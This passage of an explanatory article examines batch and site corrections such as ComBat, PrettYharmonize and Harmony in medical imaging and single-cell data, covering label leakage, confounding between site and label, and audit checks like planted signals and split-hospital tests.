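| Death from sepsis (AUROC) | independent | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Where site and label were independent, leaving the label out of the correction did no harm, but no correction improved much on pooling the data. Nieto and colleagues accept that correction might help with other data, such as data with more sites or fewer people per site. They also tested only on people from the training sites, so a correction might still help at a new hospital.

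### How the test labels enter the data

ComBat's formula, rearranged, shows where the labels come in:

corrected y = (y − γ) / δ + (1 − 1/δ) × (α + Xβ)

The first term depends on the scan, but the second depends only on the covariates X entered for that person. If X includes the label, the label goes into the corrected data whatever the scan looks like. If the site does not change the spread (δ = 1), the second term is zero. If the site doubles the spread (δ = 2), half of the label's expected effect is added to the feature. A model with thousands of features can combine many of these small contributions.

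Nieto and colleagues conclude that this leakage drives the improvements reported for ComBat when site and label are linked. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because their own method achieved an error of 4.1 years without using the test ages.

### Correcting each person under every possible label

Their method, PrettYharmonize, replaces the missing test label with each value it could have:

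1. Set aside part of the training data. Fit ComBat on the rest with the true labels protected, and train a first model on the corrected result.
2. Correct each person who was set aside several times, once for each possible label. For age, use a series of evenly spaced ages.
3. Record the first model's prediction for each corrected version.
4. Repeat until every person in the training data has a list of predictions, then train a second model to predict the true label from that list.
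5. Refit ComBat and the first model on all the training data. For a new patient, correct the scan under every possible label and give the list of predictions to the second model.

A scan corrected under the right label should keep its signal, while correction under a wrong label should distort it, so the second model can learn to tell the two apart. No step uses a test label.

However, the list of predictions can reveal the site. In the earlier example, where A's scanner doubles the random variation and the disease adds 1, a reading of 3 becomes 1 or 0.5, depending on the diagnosis entered, and a reading of 5 becomes 2 or 1.5. The gap is 0.5 for every scan from A because it equals (1 − 1/δ) times the disease effect. If B's scanner changes nothing, the gap for its scans is always 0. A linear first model passes these gaps on to its scores, so the second model could use them to identify the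 hospital. Nieto and colleagues used linear first models for all four real tasks but did not test whether this happened.

### When site alone would pass the test

The test sets with linked sites and labels cannot show whether a method with an error of 4.1 years got there by reading age from the brain, by identifying the site, or by both. The average and spread of ages that Nieto and colleagues give for each collection imply that guessing the average age at a person's site would be wrong by only about 3.5 years. That is a smaller error than that of any version they tested, including the ones that used the true ages.

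The sepsis result is the most suspicious. Trying every label gave an AUROC of 0.86, well above the 0.79 for ComBat with the true test labels. Guessing the labels seems unlikely to beat knowing them unless the second model adds something else. It may be using site, which would give an AUROC of 0.97 by itself. Combining several predictions may also help in its own right, and Nieto and colleagues say that further research is needed to separate this benefit from that of the correction.

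The uniharmony software includes the method, and its tutorial *Impact of Effects of Site in ML* explains that when a model relies on a link between site and label, removing the site effect should lower its measured performance. An improvement on a test set with the same link is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked.

A better test would use people whose ages are not typical of their site's training data. One of the four collections contains 818 people aged 19 to 85, but the experiment used only 118 of them, aged 27 to 40. The trained model could have been tested on the others. If it relied on site, it would predict an age of about 33 for a 65-year-old from that collection.

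If there are no such people, the auditor can at least account for site when calculating the score, for example by scoring each site separately. Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021), in *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies due to incomplete removal*, corrected both the training and the test data in simulations and real brain scans. Their accuracy estimates were still too high, or occasionally too low, unless they also controlled for site when calculating them.

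### Simulated data with only a site effect

Nieto and colleagues did have one test that would reveal whether a model was using site. It uses eight simulated datasets from *Removing the effects of the site in brain imaging machine-learning* (Solanes, 2023), each with brain measurements for about 1,000 people from eight sites. In four datasets, the label affects the measurements and site does not. In the other four, only site affects the measurements, and it is correlated with the label. A perfect correction would leave accuracy unchanged in the first four and reduce it to 50% in the others.

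| Simulated data | Balanced accuracy without correction | With every label tried |
|---|---|---|
| Real signal, simple | 72.9%, 82.7% | 72.1%, 82.9% |
| Real signal, interactions between features | 79.4%, 72.2% | 79.5%, 70.7% |
| Site effect only, simple | 76.1%, 75.4% | 54.2%, 52.4% |
| Site effect only, interactions between features | 77.5%, 82.8% | 56.2%, 58.8% |

The method kept nearly all of the real signal and removed most of the site effect. Three of the four site-only sets still gave accuracies above about 53%, which chance would rarely produce with 1,000 people, though Nieto and colleagues call the removal successful. More of the site effect remained where it involved interactions between features. Solanes found the same weakness in ordinary ComBat, which removed simple site effects but left complex ones that could bias a support vector machine.

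These results are better evidence than the linked test sets, but they leave out the most important case, because no simulated set contains both a real signal and a site effect. In the site-only sets, the label has no effect within a site, so ComBat has almost no label effect to add back, and the gap between the corrected versions of a person's data nearly disappears. The second model therefore can't use that gap to identify the site, although it might be able to with real patients.

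### Correcting all the data before splitting them

Correcting the whole collection before splitting it causes the simpler leak described earlier. Marzi and Barucci measured the size of this leak in their 36 brain-imaging data sets. They predicted age from either the cortex's thickness or its fractal dimension, which measures how intricately it folds.

Correcting all the data before splitting off the test set gave an average error of 7.35 years when predicting age from thickness across the whole age range, against 7.55 years when the correction was fitted on the training data alone. From fractal dimension, the errors were 5.48 and 5.60 years. Correcting first looked better in seven of the eight comparisons, including separate analyses of children, adolescents and adults. The differences were small, though in simulations they grew as the number of people per site fell. Both versions protected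 age, so both used the ages of the test participants. The comparison therefore measures only the additional leak from fitting the correction on test data.

The same mistake affects the site classifier more, which makes it a particular problem for an audit. Suppose a site has five scans and the correction subtracts their average, so the corrected values sum to zero. If four of them go into the training set and average 0.1, the fifth must be −0.4. A classifier that learns that this site's values are slightly high will tend to assign the fifth scan to another site. Its accuracy can then fall below chance, which hides any remaining trace of the site.

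Marzi and Barucci saw this in simulated data from 36 sites with 25 people each, where guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. The site classifier was right 1.0% of the time when they corrected first and 2.7% when they fitted ComBat on the training data. In the real scans of children from 11 sites, the classifier's balanced accuracy on cortical thickness fell from 45% before correction to 9%, the chance level, when they corrected first, but only to 13% with the proper procedure. Correcting first made the site trace seem to disappear in about half of the eight analyses, while the proper procedure removed it in only one.

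### Eight corrections with nothing to correct

In single-cell genomics, researchers often don't know the cell-type labels that a correction should preserve. They usually correct the data first and then group the cells to find out which types are present. If the correction merged two types, they can't detect the loss from the corrected data.

Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested eight popular corrections on data that needed none. They took public data sets of blood, brain, heart and intestinal cells, randomly split the cells in each into two halves, and labeled the halves as separate batches. A good correction should change almost nothing in such data. They repeated the split 25 times and compared the data before and after correction in three ways.

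The first comparison measured how much each method changed a cell's 30 nearest neighbours. ComBat and Harmony, a method designed for single cells, changed them least. After MNN, scVI or LIGER, the original neighbours had on average moved so far away that none were still among the closest 30.

Next, they grouped the cells and measured how well the groups matched the original ones, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. On one set of blood cells, ComBat scored 0.93, Harmony 0.92 and Seurat 0.82. MNN, scVI, LIGER, BBKNN and ComBat-seq scored much lower. Some of the new groups consisted mostly of cells from one pretend batch, so the correction had created the kind of batch effect it was supposed to remove.

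For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted also discarded half of the sequencing reads from one batch in two of the data sets and applied no correction. Only ComBat and Harmony changed the groups less than discarding the reads did in both data sets.

In the third comparison, they looked for genes that differ between two types of immune cell, B cells and CD8+ T cells. Among the 2,000 most variable genes, they found 179 in the original data but more than 800 after correction with MNN or Seurat. ComBat also failed when the test included the pretend batch as a covariate. In intestinal cells, the test with that covariate found about 200 genes in the original data and about 1,900 after ComBat, MNN or Seurat.

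Only Harmony did well in all three comparisons, and it is the only method Antonsson and Melsted recommend. Harmony shifts batches separately within small groups of similar cells, and makes smaller corrections where the batches are already well mixed. When they changed its settings to weaken this limit, the results got worse. Harmony did better in the third comparison partly because it adjusts only the embedding used for grouping and leaves the gene readings unchanged. More generally, they suggest correcting the data for grouping, then testing the uncorrected readings with the batch as a covariate.

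Passing this test is not enough to justify choosing a correction, because leaving the data unchanged would also pass perfectly. Antonsson and Melsted note that other comparisons found newer methods better than ComBat at removing real batch effects. Random halves also contain nearly the same mix of cell types, which is when ComBat does the least harm. *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis*, a review, warns that linear corrections assume the same mix in every batch and tend to over-correct when the mix differs. ComBat's good result on groups and neighbours therefore does not carry over to batches with different cells, or to hospitals with different patients.

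### Why scores for mixing favour over-correction

Many comparisons rank corrections by how well the batches mix afterwards. A correction that replaced every patient's embedding with random numbers would score almost perfectly on these measures, even though the embeddings would contain no information about any patient. Each scan's neighbours would come from the two hospitals in the expected proportions, LISI would be close to its maximum, and a site classifier would do no better than chance.

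Less extreme corrections also score better when they erase real signals. In the simulated cell samples described earlier, erasing the difference between cell types raised the average LISI. Calculating the score within each label removes that incentive but still does not penalise a correction for losing the disease signal.

Bioconductor recommends checking for such losses by grouping each batch's cells separately before correction, then seeing whether the same cells still group together afterwards. Cells from one batch have no batch effect between them, so their structure should survive. In Bioconductor's example, which used MNN to correct two sets of blood cells, the adjusted Rand index between the groupings before and after correction was 0.74 for one set and 0.83 for the other. For MNN, Bioconductor also suggests checking how much of the variation within each batch was lost. It treats a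 loss of more than 10% as a sign that the correction removed real biological variation, and the loss in the example was under 1%.

An auditor can run the same check on the scans from one hospital, but it would miss the signal that centring removes from the pooled data, because subtracting a constant from all of a hospital's scans leaves the distances between them unchanged.

### Planting a signal

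A planted signal can reveal that loss because the auditor knows the signal's original size. The auditor could take 20 healthy patients from each of the two hospitals and assign a mock diagnosis to 16 from A and four from B, which reproduces the V of 0.6 in the real data. The auditor then adds a known shift to some features of the patients with the mock diagnosis, runs the correction as planned, and measures how much of the shift remains. Centring should leave about 64% of it on average, and a correction that protects the label should leave about 100%.

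Results from 20 patients per hospital will be noisy, so the auditor should repeat this with different random choices. Trying several sizes of shift would also help, since a correction may preserve an obvious signal and lose a faint one.

For image models, adding the signal to the scan, such as a faint shadow in the lung, and then computing the embedding is more realistic than shifting a few of the embedding's numbers directly. A foundation model may spread the shadow over hundreds of numbers, some of which also vary with the scanner, so shifting only a few would make the correction's task too easy. The disease's actual signs may overlap with the scanner's effects more than even a realistic shadow does.

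The auditor can also plant a site effect, such as a slight change in contrast in every scan from A. The correction should remove the contrast change and keep the shadow. The simulated sets that Nieto and colleagues used did not combine the two. The auditor should then test the disease model on data where the pretend diagnosis is equally common at both hospitals, so that recognising the contrast change doesn't help.

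### Splitting one hospital into two

The pretended-batch check needs only one hospital and no artificial signal. The auditor randomly divides the hospital's scans in half, labels the halves as different hospitals, and compares the embeddings and the disease model's predictions with and without correction. Some change is normal. With 50 scans in each half, a feature's average in one half will typically differ from its overall average by about 0.1 standard deviations, and centring will move every scan by that amount. ComBat's shrinkage should make the movement smaller. Much larger changes mean that the correction is creating differences between groups that differ only by chance.

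An uneven split makes the check more demanding. If the hospital has enough patients with each label, the auditor can put 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones in the first pretend hospital, and the rest in the second. There is still no batch effect, so a perfect correction would do nothing, but a correction that treats disease differences as site differences will weaken the disease signal. ComBat run without the label could pass the check with random halves but fail it with this split.

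This check complements the check on data with no signal, which detects false signals like those confound-leakage creates. A correction that deletes everything would pass the no-signal check but fail the planted-signal and pretended-batch checks.

### Measuring both removal and preservation

An auditor needs two figures to compare corrections on real data:

site information removed = 1 − (site accuracy after − chance) / (site accuracy before − chance)

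label information kept = (AUROC after − 0.5) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

In the children's cortical thickness data, ComBat reduced the site classifier's accuracy from 45% to 13% (chance is 9%), so by this measure it removed about 89% of the site information. Correcting the data before splitting them into training and test sets would have made the removal look like 100%. The site classifier should be flexible and run within each label, for the reasons given earlier.

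The second figure must come from a test set where site and label are independent. In the dementia data where they were linked, ComBat without the label lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.64, which would mean it kept only 44% of the label information. But some of the original 0.81 may have come from recognising the site, and losing that part would be an improvement. When site and label were independent, the AUROC stayed at 0.71 after the same correction, so no label information was lost. Neither figure measures how much the correction would remove from a signal that really is linked to site, so the planted signal is still necessary.

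Averaging the percentage of site information removed and the percentage of label information kept would hide the trade-off between them. A correction that does nothing scores 0% and 100%, and one that outputs random numbers scores 100% and 0%, so both average 50%. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* used four measures of batch removal and six of preserved biological signal to compare seven corrections on images of cells. For a disease model, the auditor can set the minimum label information a correction must keep before seeing any results, and then choose the correction that removes the most site information while meeting that minimum.
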